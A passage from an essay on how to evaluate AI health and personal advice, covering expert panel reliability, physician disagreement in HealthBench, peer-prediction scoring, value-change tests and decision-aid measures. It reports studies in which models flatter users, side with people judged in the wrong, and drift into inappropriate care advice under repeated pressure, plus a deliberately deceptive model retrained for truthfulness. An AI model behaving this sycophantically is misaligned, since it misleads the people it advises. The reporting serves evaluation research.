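| Hysterectomy | Inappropriate or not | 70% to 88% | 0.51 |

The panels on heart procedures agreed about 95% of the time on what was inappropriate, yet their kappa was barely higher than the kappa for hysterectomy. The figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement for the heart procedures, probably because the panels called few of those scenarios inappropriate.

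Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's verdicts to real patients. The share of operations that counted as inappropriate could be twice as high under one panel's verdicts as under another's, while the share that counted as necessary varied by 20%. The researchers concluded that the method can help compare groups of patients but shouldn't, by itself, direct the care of any one patient.

Later papers describe similar numbers differently. Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues reviewed 37 studies in *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity* (2012) and found kappas of 0.52 to 0.83 between panels, and 0.64 to 0.81 when researchers repeated the ratings. But *Engaging Patients and Caregivers Managing Rare Diseases*, a plan for panels that would include patients, says the reproducibility of panels, online or in person, is "rarely better than moderate".

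A panel can also spend most of its effort on scenarios that match no real patient. In *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels*, three panels rated 2,894 scenarios, but the 1,020 real patients matched only 259 of them.

Panels seem able to get facts right before the trials are in. In 1984, when only one randomised trial existed, a panel rated surgery to clear the main artery in the neck. Fitch and colleagues report that six more trials over the next 14 years confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 scenarios, which covered about 30% of the operations doctors were performing, and contradicted none. In another study, heart patients who received a procedure that a panel had called necessary were less likely to die than those who didn't, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

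Fitch and colleagues suspect that the method works best when the evidence is solid and the outcomes are fairly objective. This would explain why panels had more trouble with hysterectomy. The evidence for it was weaker, and it is often done for pain or bleeding, which some women mind much more than others. In the surgery tree, the complication rates in (b) and (c) are more like the heart procedures, while the conclusion in (f) is more like hysterectomy.

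### Why physicians disagree about AI advice

OpenAI's HealthBench, which grades health advice against criteria that physicians wrote, also contains many disagreements between physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a reply met a criterion. The judgments cover 29,511 reply-criterion pairs, most of which have two judgments.

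The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They judged that the reply met the criterion 77% of the time, so kappa would be about 0.36, very close to the kappa in the invented example above.

Borgohain and Mariathas first examined why the verdicts vary. They counted each "met" as 1 and each "not met" as 0, then split the variance by source. Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for only 2.4%, and differences in how hard the criteria were to meet accounted for 15.8%. Neither difference explained the remaining 81.8%.

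This remainder includes both disagreement between physicians and differences in quality that both physicians noticed, because Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no term for how good each reply was. They mostly discuss it as disagreement. Pairs of physicians disagreed about 22% of the time, which corresponds to a variance of about 0.11, and the whole remainder is 0.148. On these figures, roughly a quarter of it reflects physicians agreeing that some replies were better than others.

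The analysis rules out some simple explanations for the disagreement. A few eccentric physicians didn't cause it, since leaving out the votes of the seven most unusual ones lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. No two medical specialties differed significantly. The criterion explained 15.8% of the variation in verdicts but only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, so rewriting the worst criteria wouldn't reduce disagreement much. A predictor that used simple features of the text, such as length, was slightly better than guessing at identifying disputed cases, and one that used a model's numerical representation of the text was no better than guessing.

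The most useful result concerns uncertainty. For 8,526 cases, a separate group of physicians had already labelled the conversation by whether it left anything uncertain, and why:

| Label | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

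When context was missing or wording was ambiguous, the odds of disagreement (the probability of disagreement divided by the probability of agreement) were 0.28 ÷ 0.72, or 0.39. This was about 2.55 times the odds when there was no uncertainty, which were 0.15. Genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference.

Physicians agreed just as well when medicine had no clear answer. They were grading a reply, not settling the medical question, and they can agree that a good reply admits the evidence is unclear. But if the conversation leaves out the patient's age or other illnesses, each grader may picture a different patient, as the eye specialists did with dry eyes.

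Test designers can supply the missing facts or make clear that the right response is to ask for them. If the surgery case never mentions night driving, one grader may penalise an answer for ignoring glare while another lets it pass. Designers could also use more than two graders per case, since a disagreement between two graders doesn't show which view is more common. They could report scores separately for disputed cases, where an answer marked wrong may only have matched the other physician's view.

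Better cases would remove only some of the disagreement, though. The uncertainty labels explain about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and missing context wasn't assigned at random, so those conversations may have been harder to grade for other reasons. No physician graded the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas can't tell how much of the disagreement reflects stable differences of opinion and how much would change if the same physician graded the case again a week later. The second part could be large, since in a study they cite, pathologists who re-examined biopsies with abnormal but not cancerous cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

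### Learning from disagreement

A median or majority vote discards most of the information in raters' disagreements. Two well-known methods try to use that information, one by estimating which raters are reliable and the other by asking each rater to predict the others' answers.

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published their model of rater error in 1979, using anaesthetists' assessments of patients as the example. They assumed that each case has one true answer, which nobody sees, and that each rater has their own error rates. The calculation starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote. It estimates each rater's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

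Suppose the model has learned that one doctor gives the right verdict 95% of the time and two others give it 60% of the time. The reliable doctor says a reply fails a criterion, and the other two say it passes. If passing and failing were equally likely beforehand, the odds that it passes are:

(0.05 ÷ 0.95) × (0.60 ÷ 0.40) × (0.60 ÷ 0.40) = 0.12

This is a probability of about 11%, so the model's answer matches the reliable doctor's rather than the majority's. The method needs enough judgments from each rater to estimate their error rates, and it assumes that raters err independently.

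Drazen Prelec, a decision-making researcher at MIT, proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. The score rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than others do, so each person should expect their honest answer to be the surprisingly common one.

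Let *x̄ₖ* be the share of people who give answer *k*, and *ȳₖ* the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. Someone who gives answer *k* and predicts the shares *yⱼ* scores:

ln(*x̄ₖ* ÷ *ȳₖ*) + sum over all answers *j* of *x̄ⱼ* ln(*yⱼ* ÷ *x̄ⱼ*)

The part before the plus sign rewards a surprisingly common answer. The rest penalizes bad predictions of the shares and is zero for a perfect prediction.

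Suppose we ask ten eye surgeons whether more than 2% of patients like the lorry driver get lasting glare. Three have treated many night drivers and say yes, and each predicts that 25% of the group will say yes. The other seven say no, and each predicts that 10% will say yes. The geometric mean of the predictions is about 13% for yes and 85% for no.

| Answer | Share | Predicted | Score for the answer | Score for the prediction | Total |
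|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 13% | +0.82 | −0.01 | +0.82 |
| No | 70% | 85% | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.35 |

The minority who said yes get the higher score, because "yes" was more than twice as common as the group expected. A related method would take "yes" as the group's verdict because it is the surprisingly popular answer. The surgeons who said no could still be right, since the method can't check anyone's medical knowledge. Prelec's scoring guarantees that nobody can expect to gain by lying when everyone else is honest. That guarantee holds for large groups whose members start from the same background beliefs, and ten surgeons are too few to rely on it.

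### Language models as the panel

Researchers have recently applied these ideas, known generally as peer prediction, to language models. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, use Prelec's formula to reward a model's responses during training. They ask the model the same true-or-false question many times, with a user pressing for one of the answers. Each response contains an answer and a prediction of how the other responses will split.

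Under pressure, the model changed 4% of its answers, down from 23%, and its accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. The training never used the correct answers, but it needed considerably more computation than methods that use them.

This is promising for questions without an answer key, but the reward only encourages the model to report what it already believes, which may be wrong. Mytsyk and colleagues make this point and cite Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, who found that polling models does not consistently improve accuracy and can amplify shared misconceptions.

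Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a different score, which doesn't ask anyone for a prediction of the group. A separate model estimates how likely one participant's answer is, then estimates it again after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer it read scores:

ln(probability after reading) − ln(probability before reading)

The score is 0.92 if the estimate rises from 20% to 50%, and −0.69 if it falls from 20% to 10%. An honest, informative answer, unlike a made-up one, should help predict what others say.

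The model making the estimates can be very weak. Qiu and colleagues took a model with 8 billion parameters that earlier training had made deceptive and retrained it on scores from a model about one sixtieth of its size, which restored most of the truthfulness it had lost. Models that judged answers directly did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, whereas peer prediction still worked when the difference in size was more than a hundredfold.

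Some schemes where models assess one another lack this protection. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), each model ranks all the anonymous answers, including its own. The rankings produce a collective opinion, but the procedure itself gives a model no reason to rank honestly.

### When the experts want different things

All of these methods work best when experts disagree because some know more than others, and work poorly when the experts know the same facts but care about different things.

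Suppose five doctors agree about each patient's risk of lasting symptoms from surgery to correct their eyesight. Three would accept a 2% risk to be rid of glasses, and two would accept only 0.5%. Of 100 patients, 40 have a risk below 0.5%, 40 have a risk between 0.5% and 2%, and 20 have a higher risk. The first three doctors recommend surgery for 80 patients, and the other two recommend it for 40. Fitting the Dawid–Skene model to these recommendations will give surgery as the right answer for 80 patients, and give the two more cautious doctors a 50% error rate on those patients.

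If a cautious doctor replaces one of the bolder ones, the model's estimate will be that surgery is right for only 40 patients and that the bolder doctors wrongly recommend it to 40 of the other 60, even though the patients and the risks haven't changed. The model has to classify one group of doctors as mistaken because it assumes one true answer per patient and doesn't account for the patient's own tolerance of risk.

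Prelec's method works better in one respect, because he designed it for subjective questions as well as factual ones. Suppose the ten surgeons say whether they would have the operation themselves. Three say they would keep their glasses, and the group predicted about 13%, so the answers and predictions are the same as in the table, and keeping the glasses scores +0.82. In the glare example, a surprisingly common answer could mean that some surgeons knew something the others didn't. Here it shows only that more surgeons like their glasses than their colleagues had guessed. The method may have drawn out honest answers, but they describe the surgeons' own preferences.

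A larger panel doesn't solve this. Asking a thousand surgeons instead of ten would estimate more precisely what surgeons want, but the lorry driver may want something else. Qiu and colleagues prove that their method still approximately rewards honesty when participants start from different beliefs, provided there are enough participants and they all come from the same broad population, but that result is about whether participants answer honestly.

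### AI advice against the best of Reddit

The problem is easy to miss when a panel judges everyday advice. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post, it compares the highest-voted comment, another well-rated comment, and replies from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5. The judges were 161 people who gave advice for a living, such as teachers, recruiters, therapists and personal trainers. Each rated and ranked the replies to two posts without knowing who had written them.

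Raters found replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 more effective, clearer, more supportive and better tailored to the person than the highest-voted comments, and they were more willing to seek advice from the same source again. The models' lead grew when raters ranked the replies by their likely benefit over several months. Raters preferred the AI replies even though they could often identify them as AI when asked at the end. GPT-4o did slightly better than GPT-5 on most of the ratings, but the difference in their rankings could be due to chance.

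Unlike a RAND/UCLA panel, the raters read no common summary of the evidence and never discussed their ratings. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that some of them may not technically be experts. Length may also have helped the models, as it does with rubrics. For the 25 posts in a follow-up, GPT-4o's replies averaged 191 words and the top Reddit comments averaged 113.

In that follow-up, 49 new raters compared edited versions of the replies. When a model freely improved the Reddit comments, they grew to 317 words on average and ranked best overall. When it followed the first group's suggestions and kept the comments to about 120 words, they ranked last. Length plausibly explains part of this difference, but the two versions also differed in content.

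Nobody asked the people who wrote the posts what they thought of the replies. The raters judged whether each reply was tailored to the poster and likely to work, but they knew only what the post said. If someone writes that they can't stick to a study plan, a teacher may think a detailed timetable is excellent advice, but the person may have wanted to hear that it was reasonable to drop the course. The experiment shows that people who give advice professionally tend to prefer the models' advice, but it can't show which reply suited the person who asked.

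### What doctors think patients want

Doctors know more about their patients than Reddit raters know about a stranger, but they can still badly misjudge what patients care about. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis*, a 2012 *BMJ* article by Albert Mulley, Chris Trimble and Glyn Elwyn, cites evidence that doctors believed 71% of patients with breast cancer would rate keeping their breast as a top priority, but only 7% did. Doctors also thought 96% of patients considering chemotherapy would give top priority to living as long as possible, but 59% did.

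These figures compare doctors' beliefs about patients in general with what patients said, so they don't show how often a doctor misjudges an individual patient. A doctor who asks may do much better, but a panel rating written scenarios can't ask, and the RAND/UCLA method tells its members to imagine an average patient. Even its definition of "appropriate" requires them to weigh benefits such as less anxiety against harms such as pain. Fitch and colleagues accept that a patient may reasonably prefer an option other than the one the panel recommends, because of their view of the risk or their religious values.

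An evaluator can reduce the problem by writing the preferences into the scenario. Suppose the nine eye specialists consider the lorry driver three times:

| What the scenario says about the driver | Ratings | Median | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about preferences | 2, 3, 3, 4, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 6 | Uncertain, with disagreement |
| Would accept some glare to be free of glasses | 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | Appropriate |
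| Would rather wear glasses than risk any glare | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | Inappropriate |

Answer A from the rubric example told the driver to go ahead, so it matches the panel in only one of the two scenarios that state a preference. Answer B matches the panel in both because it made the advice depend on how the driver felt about glare. The panel is good at judging whether a recommendation fits the medical facts and a stated preference, but it cannot know which of the two preferences the driver has.

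## Testing whether advice follows the person's values

An evaluator doesn't need to know what a person should do to test whether a system uses that person's preferences. The evaluator asks the same question twice, keeping the facts the same and changing only what the person says they care about. If the recommendation should change and doesn't, the system isn't using the preference properly, regardless of its explanation. The evaluator then changes something irrelevant and checks that the recommendation stays the same.

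### Where the advice should flip

Suppose two lorry drivers have the same eyes, age, job and finances. Each has a 1% chance of lasting glare from surgery and would pay $3,000 to be rid of glasses. Surgery would cost each of them $1,000 more than glasses over ten years. They differ only on (e): the first would pay $50,000 to avoid having lasting glare for certain, and the second would pay $400,000. In the symbols of the toy calculation, the expected value of choosing surgery over glasses is:

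*V* = *G* − *pS* − *K*

This is $3,000 − $500 − $1,000 = $1,500 for the first driver, who should have the operation. For the second it is $3,000 − $4,000 − $1,000 = −$2,000, so glasses are better. The advice should flip where *V* is zero:

*S* = (*G* − *K*) ÷ *p* = $2,000 ÷ 0.01 = $200,000

Surgery is the better choice for these drivers unless lasting glare is more than about 67 times as bad as ten years of glasses.

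Knowing the flip point allows a stricter test than checking whether advice changes in the right direction. A system that switches to glasses at $20,000 passes the direction check but is far too cautious. The flip point also shows when advice shouldn't change, since drivers who would pay $250,000 and $400,000 should both keep their glasses. The flip point depends on the facts as well as the person's values, and would be $100,000 if the risk were 2%. A system can therefore respond perfectly to values and still give bad advice because it has the wrong risk rate.

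An evaluator could start with the first driver, for whom surgery is better, and make these changes one at a time:

| Change | Correct recommendation |
|---|---|
| The driver would pay $400,000 to avoid glare | Glasses |
| The driver's risk of glare is 5% | Glasses |
| A friend has told the driver that most patients get glare | Surgery |
| The message lists glasses before surgery | Surgery |
| The driver has a different name | Surgery |

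A system that always recommends surgery before the driver can reply, like answer C in the rubric example, would fail the first two rows but pass the other three, so checking for consistency isn't enough.

### Basu's pilot study

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) ran a small version of this test on four models. It used two cases based on notes about patients in Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. One patient was on chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

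Each case came in 13 versions, one with no stated preference and 12 with a sentence such as "I prefer the safest option even if potential benefit is smaller." The sentences took opposite positions on six subjects: risk, cost, natural treatments, the burden of treatment, quality against length of life, and how much the patient wanted to decide alone. Two cases, 13 versions and four models make 104 trials. In each, the model made a recommendation and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5. Basu calculated four measures:

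- Default value orientation: the average rating when the patient states no preference.
- Value sensitivity index: how far a stated preference moves the rating in either direction, divided by four, the largest move the scale allows.
- Directional concordance rate: how often the rating moves the expected way, out of the eight preferences for which Basu predicted a direction.
- Value acknowledgment rate: how often the model reports that it acknowledged a stated preference.

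| Model | Default | Sensitivity | Right direction | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 75% | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.18 | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.13 | 62.5% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 100% | 100% |

The ratings changed by 0.5 to 1.1 points on average, or 13% to 27% of the possible range. The paper's text also gives 3% to 7%, which doesn't fit its index. The models reported acknowledging the patient's values every time, even when the rating didn't change. A rubric's "values" criterion that only checks for a mention of the patient's preferences would therefore have given all four models full marks.

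Low sensitivity isn't always a fault, because someone with chest discomfort may need the same tests whatever they think of natural remedies. The scale also limits how far a rating can move, since a default of 2 can go down by only one point but up by three. This may be why Claude's and Gemini's ratings moved two points for a patient willing to take risks and only half a point for one who wanted safety. GPT-5.2's rating started higher and moved half a point for the first patient and one and a half points for the second.

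Basu then tried six changes to the prompt on GPT-5.2, using only the heart case, for another 78 trials. The table converts the published averages into the total number of points the ratings moved across the 12 preferences:

| Addition to the prompt | Points moved | Right direction, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 |
| List the patient's values first | 7 | 4 |
| Score every option in a decision matrix | 11 | 5 |
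| Explain what opposite values would change | 11 | 4 |
| Worked examples | 11 | 4 |
| Review by a second "ethics auditor" prompt | 8 | 4 |
| Report the model's own default leanings | 11 | 5 |

The two best remedies each got one more direction right, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The auditor's review couldn't have helped, because Basu recorded the comments but never sent them back to change the recommendation, so its result isn't evidence against giving this check to a separate worker.

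This was a pilot with two patients, and each model was given each version once. The models rated their own advice on a scale that nobody had checked against clinicians' judgment, so a rating could shift without any real change in the advice. Newer models have since replaced all four.

### Larger tests

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) used 50 medical dilemmas, each with two defensible options, and examined the models' choices rather than their self-ratings. For three models, the researchers either reworded the sentences about the patient's values or reversed the values, so that a patient who had preferred one treatment now preferred the other. Repeating the original question changed 3% of decisions, rewording changed less than 9%, and reversing the values changed 23%.

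The models clearly responded more to the meaning than to the wording, but about three quarters of the decisions stayed the same after a reversal. Nobody knows how many should have changed, because the dilemmas have no calculated point at which the decision should flip, and the 25 physicians on the study's panel judged only the original versions.

In the same study, neither option won more than 70% of the physicians in 24 of the 50 cases, but most models, following their own priorities, gave the same recommendation nearly every time. People who consult the same model will therefore tend to hear the same view, even on questions that divide doctors. Chandak and colleagues also estimated that the physicians together gave patients' autonomy 44% of the weight in their decisions, while GPT-5.2 gave it 6% and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol gave it 12%. These percentages are less certain, since they depend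 on which values the researchers thought each option served.

Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, studied a decision much like the surgery question. An unruptured aneurysm, a bulge in an artery in the brain, may burst if doctors leave it alone, but treating it is also dangerous. The researchers put 67 real cases to three models in several versions. In one the patient was neutral, in another they feared treatment, and in a third they feared going without it. The two fears make a natural value-change test, although the researchers didn't analyse them that way. Their counts give the number of cases in which each model recommended treatment:

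| Model | Neutral patient | Fears treatment | Fears no treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.4 | 29 | 29 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 | 15 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21 | 24 | 20 |

The recommendations hardly reflected the patients' fears. Gemini recommended treatment slightly more often to patients who were afraid of it. Claude recommended it to them less often, mostly because it declined to commit more often (13 cases, compared with 4).

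Narayan and colleagues compared the advice with the decisions of a hospital's specialist team. Anxiety moved the advice towards the team's choice 10 times and away from it 18 times. They count moving away as harmful, but that depends on whether the fear is a lasting preference or a passing worry that better information would settle.

### Following values without flattery

The toy calculation helps separate the two. What the driver says can change *G* and *S*, because they describe what the driver wants, but it shouldn't change *p* or *K*. For example, "I couldn't bear glare at work" is a reason to recommend glasses, but "I'm sure I'll be fine" is not a reason to lower the 1% risk. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a test that applies a similar distinction, labelling each of the user's claims so that the grader can tell appropriate agreement from agreement with a claim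 that needed correcting.

Models can also follow preferences too readily. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, wrote 450 cases in which someone asks about care for an older parent, a child or an animal. In some conversations, the person kept asking for an option that clinical sources rank as worse. Among cases that a model had answered appropriately when the person stated no preference, five turns of these requests raised the share ending in inappropriate advice by 10 to 51 percentage points, compared with neutral conversations. Changing only how the person communicated, for example by adding guilt or a claim to know the patient best, raised that share by 2 to 7 points.

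Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7% of these cases at first, 42% after one follow-up and 70% by the fifth turn, so a single-message test would have missed most of the problem. The size of the effect is less certain because a model did the judging. On a sample of conversations, the model judge found an increase of 47 points, while two medical trainees found increases of 20 and 17.

The effect was about the same whether the older patient or their adult child asked for the worse option. When the child made the request, the models rarely asked what the patient wanted or suggested finding out. They did so in 13% of the replies where the advice had become inappropriate and 18% of the final replies where it hadn't. An evaluator therefore also needs to leave the person's preference out of some messages and check whether the system asks for it.

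### Why users' approval is a poor score

Asking users whether the advice was good is a flawed way to check that it suited them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reports an experiment that shows why. The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

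The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an agreeable or a critical chatbot for eight turns.

| Effect of agreeable replies, compared with critical ones | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
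|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | 43% and 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 21% and 28% lower | 10% lower |

Participants also rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to return for similar advice. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that they considered the agreeable and critical AIs equally objective. A score based on approval would therefore have favoured the agreeable AI, and users wouldn't have noticed the bias. Training can make this worse, since *ELEPHANT* (2025) found that the preference data used to train models also rewards this kind of flattery.

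There was no neutral reply for comparison, so some of the difference may come from critical replies making people doubt themselves. The models were also from the GPT-4o era, and quarrels differ from medical choices. But approval is suspect in the surgery question too, because a driver who already wants the operation will probably like an answer that recommends it. A narrower question would be more useful, such as whether the system correctly described how the driver feels about glare.

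Flattery is also hard to measure from the tone of a reply. *FIGS* (2026) points out that *ELEPHANT* counts warmth towards its flattery scores, so a reply can pass by being cold. A better test is to describe the same quarrel from each side. As *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) explains, a model that sides with both people contradicts itself. For the surgery question, the first driver could send two messages with the same dollar amounts, one saying they are leaning towards surgery and the other towards glasses. The model should recommend surgery both times.

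### Rewording and reordering

The evaluator should ask the original question several times before rewording it, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. In the study by Chandak and colleagues, some of the decisions that changed after rewording would probably have changed even with the original wording.

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found that describing identical probabilities as gains or as losses changed models' advice more than repeated runs did. In the surgery test, "99 in 100 patients have no lasting glare" and "1 in 100 patients has lasting glare" should lead to the same recommendation. Narayan and colleagues found a similar problem when they rewrote a clinician's description as the patient's own neutral account. Gemini stopped recommending treatment in seven cases and did not start recommending it in any.

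The order of the options can also affect a model's advice. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that reversing the order changed 14.3% of a model's verdicts on difficult moral dilemmas. After the researchers trained the model on its own moral arguments, this fell to 6.6%, but the rate at which it accepted the user's framing of a situation rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. Because training can improve one result and worsen the other, an evaluator should report the two checks separately.

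### When preferences are unformed or steered

These tests all assume the driver has a preference to state. The driver has never had lasting glare, so they may have no settled idea of how bad it would be, and any figure they give might depend on how they were asked. The same problem affects values concordance, which compares what informed patients say matters to them with the option they choose or receive.

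An adviser might also shape a person's preference and then follow it. Basu quotes a warning by Allen, Levy and Wilkinson that language models could be "subtly steering patients toward certain value hierarchies." Suppose a system describes glare as "some halos around lights" and the driver says they would pay $50,000 to avoid it. If the system had described years of struggling to see the road at night, the same driver might have said $400,000. The system could recommend surgery in the first conversation and glasses in the second, and it would pass the value-change test because each recommendation follows the amount the driver gave.

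This worry is more than theoretical. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a single conversation changed how people judged their own behaviour. But a change of mind doesn't prove that the person was steered. The longer description of glare may be more accurate, and the driver may have needed it to form any preference at all.

An evaluator could test for steering by giving each half of a large group of drivers a different accurate description, then comparing their answers. If the typical answers fall on opposite sides of the $200,000 flip point, the choice of description determines who has surgery. That result would show that one answer from one conversation is too unstable to settle the matter, though it wouldn't show which description is better.

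Delegation can make it harder to steer the driver towards the option the rest of the system favours, because the worker who asks about (e) doesn't need to know which option that is. The wording of the question could still influence the driver by accident. The worker could also ask in several ways and pass on the range of answers. If the answers run from $50,000 to $150,000, surgery is better across the whole range and the system can recommend it. If they run from $100,000 to $300,000, the system should tell the driver that the choice depends on something they haven't yet decided, and that the operation can wait.

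## What clinical decision aids are measured by

Medical researchers had to score choices like the lorry driver's long before AI models could give advice. Patient decision aids set out the options with their benefits and harms, and many also help patients work out which of these matter most to them. Some patients use them at home, and others with a doctor. To find out whether an aid works, researchers need a way to tell whether it led to better decisions.

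When one treatment is clearly best, a hospital can be judged by the share of patients needing it who get it. Sepucha and Fowler (2013), in *Measuring Decision Quality*, point out that this measure fails for choices such as whether to replace an arthritic knee. Two hospitals could each operate on 60% of their arthritis patients, one choosing people who want the operation and the other choosing people who would rather rely on exercise and painkillers. Sepucha and Fowler therefore ask whether patients were well informed and got the treatment they preferred.

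Researchers have measured patients' knowledge much more often than the match between their choices and their values. *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* (Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 86 trials. Patients took a knowledge test in 59 trials and completed a decisional conflict questionnaire in 47. Only 13 trials reported whether choices matched patients' values.

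### Knowledge and risk perception

The Hip/Knee Osteoarthritis Decision Quality Instrument is for people deciding whether to have a worn hip or knee replaced. Its developers collected facts from the medical literature and from patients, had 88 patients and 51 clinicians rate them, and tried the resulting test questions on ten more patients. The full knowledge test has nine questions, and a short version has five. Each right answer earns a point, "I am not sure" earns nothing, and the score is the percentage of questions answered correctly.

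In *Decision quality instrument for treatment of hip and knee osteoarthritis*, Sepucha, Stacey and colleagues (2011) gave an early version of the test to 382 patients and 45 clinicians. Patients averaged 61% and clinicians 78%, and patients who retook it about a month later got similar scores. So the test is fairly reliable and its scores can distinguish clinicians from patients, but it measures knowledge of key facts, not the ability to reason with them.

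The answer key is less reliable than it looks. The 2011 version asks how many people in 100 have a serious complication within three months. The correct answer was "fewer than 5", and 31% of the clinicians' answers were wrong. The 2012 version offers 1, 5, 15 and 25, and the correct answer is 5, so a patient who thinks the figure is 1 in 100 would now be marked wrong for a belief that was correct under the 2011 version.

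Researchers sometimes score questions like this separately, to measure how accurately patients perceive the risks and benefits. In the 2011 study, 66% of patients knew roughly how many people have less pain after surgery, but only 43% knew the complication rate. Most such questions give no partial credit, so when the right answer is 90, someone who says 70 gets the same zero as someone who says 30. But the size of the error matters for a decision, as it did when doubling the risk of glare halved the lorry driver's flip point.

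Personalised advice creates another difficulty because the answer key contains average rates. A system might correctly give a healthy patient their own risk as 1 in 100, and the patient might then repeat that number in response to a test question about people in general.

### Three patients and one score

In *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement*, Pedersen, Lindberg-Larsen and colleagues (2026) combined the five-question test with a question about which treatment the patient preferred. In this Danish trial, a decision counted as informed and patient-centred if the patient scored over 60% on the test and received the treatment they preferred. If a patient was unsure which treatment they preferred, the researchers counted the treatment as not matching the patient's preference.

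Here is how that works for three invented patients with bad knees:

| | Right answer | Ida | Jens | Karen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment most likely to relieve the pain | Surgery | Surgery | Surgery | Surgery |
| Months until most people resume usual activities | 2 to 6 | 2 to 6 | 2 to 6 | 2 to 6 |
| Share who need the knee replaced again within 20 years | Less than half | Less than half | Less than half | Less than half |
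| People in 100 who have less pain afterwards | 90 | 90 | 70 | 90 |
| People in 100 who have a serious complication | 5 | Not sure | 15 | 5 |
| **Knowledge score** | | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| **Preferred treatment** | | Surgery | Non-surgical | Not sure |
| **Treatment received** | | Surgery | Non-surgical | Surgery |

Only Ida's decision passes. Jens got what he wanted but scored exactly 60%, and Karen knew everything but had no clear preference.

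Other researchers draw the line slightly differently. The protocol for a German trial, *An individualized decision aid for physicians and patients for total knee replacement*, uses the same five questions but requires at least 60%, so three right answers are enough. An evaluator could also leave unsure patients out, or give them the benefit of the doubt. The share of decisions that pass then ranges from a third to all of them:

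| Treatment of unsure patients | Over 60% | At least 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Count as a mismatch | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Leave out | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Count as a match | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The stricter threshold seems better for Jens. He underestimates the benefit of surgery and thinks it is three times as dangerous as it is, so he may be avoiding it for bad reasons. But Ida passes at either threshold without knowing the complication rate. Requiring correct answers on both the main benefit and the main harm would be more sensible than setting any percentage threshold, since knowing the recovery time doesn't make up for not knowing the risk.

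How unsure patients are counted also affects results in real data. In the Danish trial, about 43% of decisions passed in one arm and 44% in the other. Unsure patients made up 15% and 13% of the two arms, and roughly half of all mismatches. Leaving them out would raise both pass rates to about 51%.

Sepucha and Fowler count unsure patients as mismatches because helping people form a preference is part of the clinician's job. This makes sense for Karen, who had a major operation without knowing whether she wanted it. It makes less sense for a driver who can't yet say how bad glare would be and keeps wearing glasses while thinking about it. Waiting is reasonable for that driver, but it would still be scored as a mismatch.

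### Three formulas for concordance

The simplest measure of values concordance compares the treatment a patient preferred with the one they received. Sepucha and Fowler report the criticism that this sets a low bar, since it shows only that people who asked for an operation got one. Two other formulas start with patients' ratings, from 0 to 10, of how much they care about five goals: relieving pain, not being limited in what they can do, avoiding surgery, avoiding long-term pain medicine and avoiding a long recovery.

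The dissonance score is the average rating of the goals that count against the treatment the patient received, so a high score suggests a poor fit. For someone who had surgery, those goals would be avoiding surgery and avoiding a long recovery.

The regression formula predicts from the ratings whether the patient would have surgery. If *L* is the rating for not being limited, *A* the rating for avoiding surgery, and *H* is 1 for a hip and 0 for a knee, then:

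*z* = −4.25 + 0.584*L* − 0.229*A* + 0.968*H*

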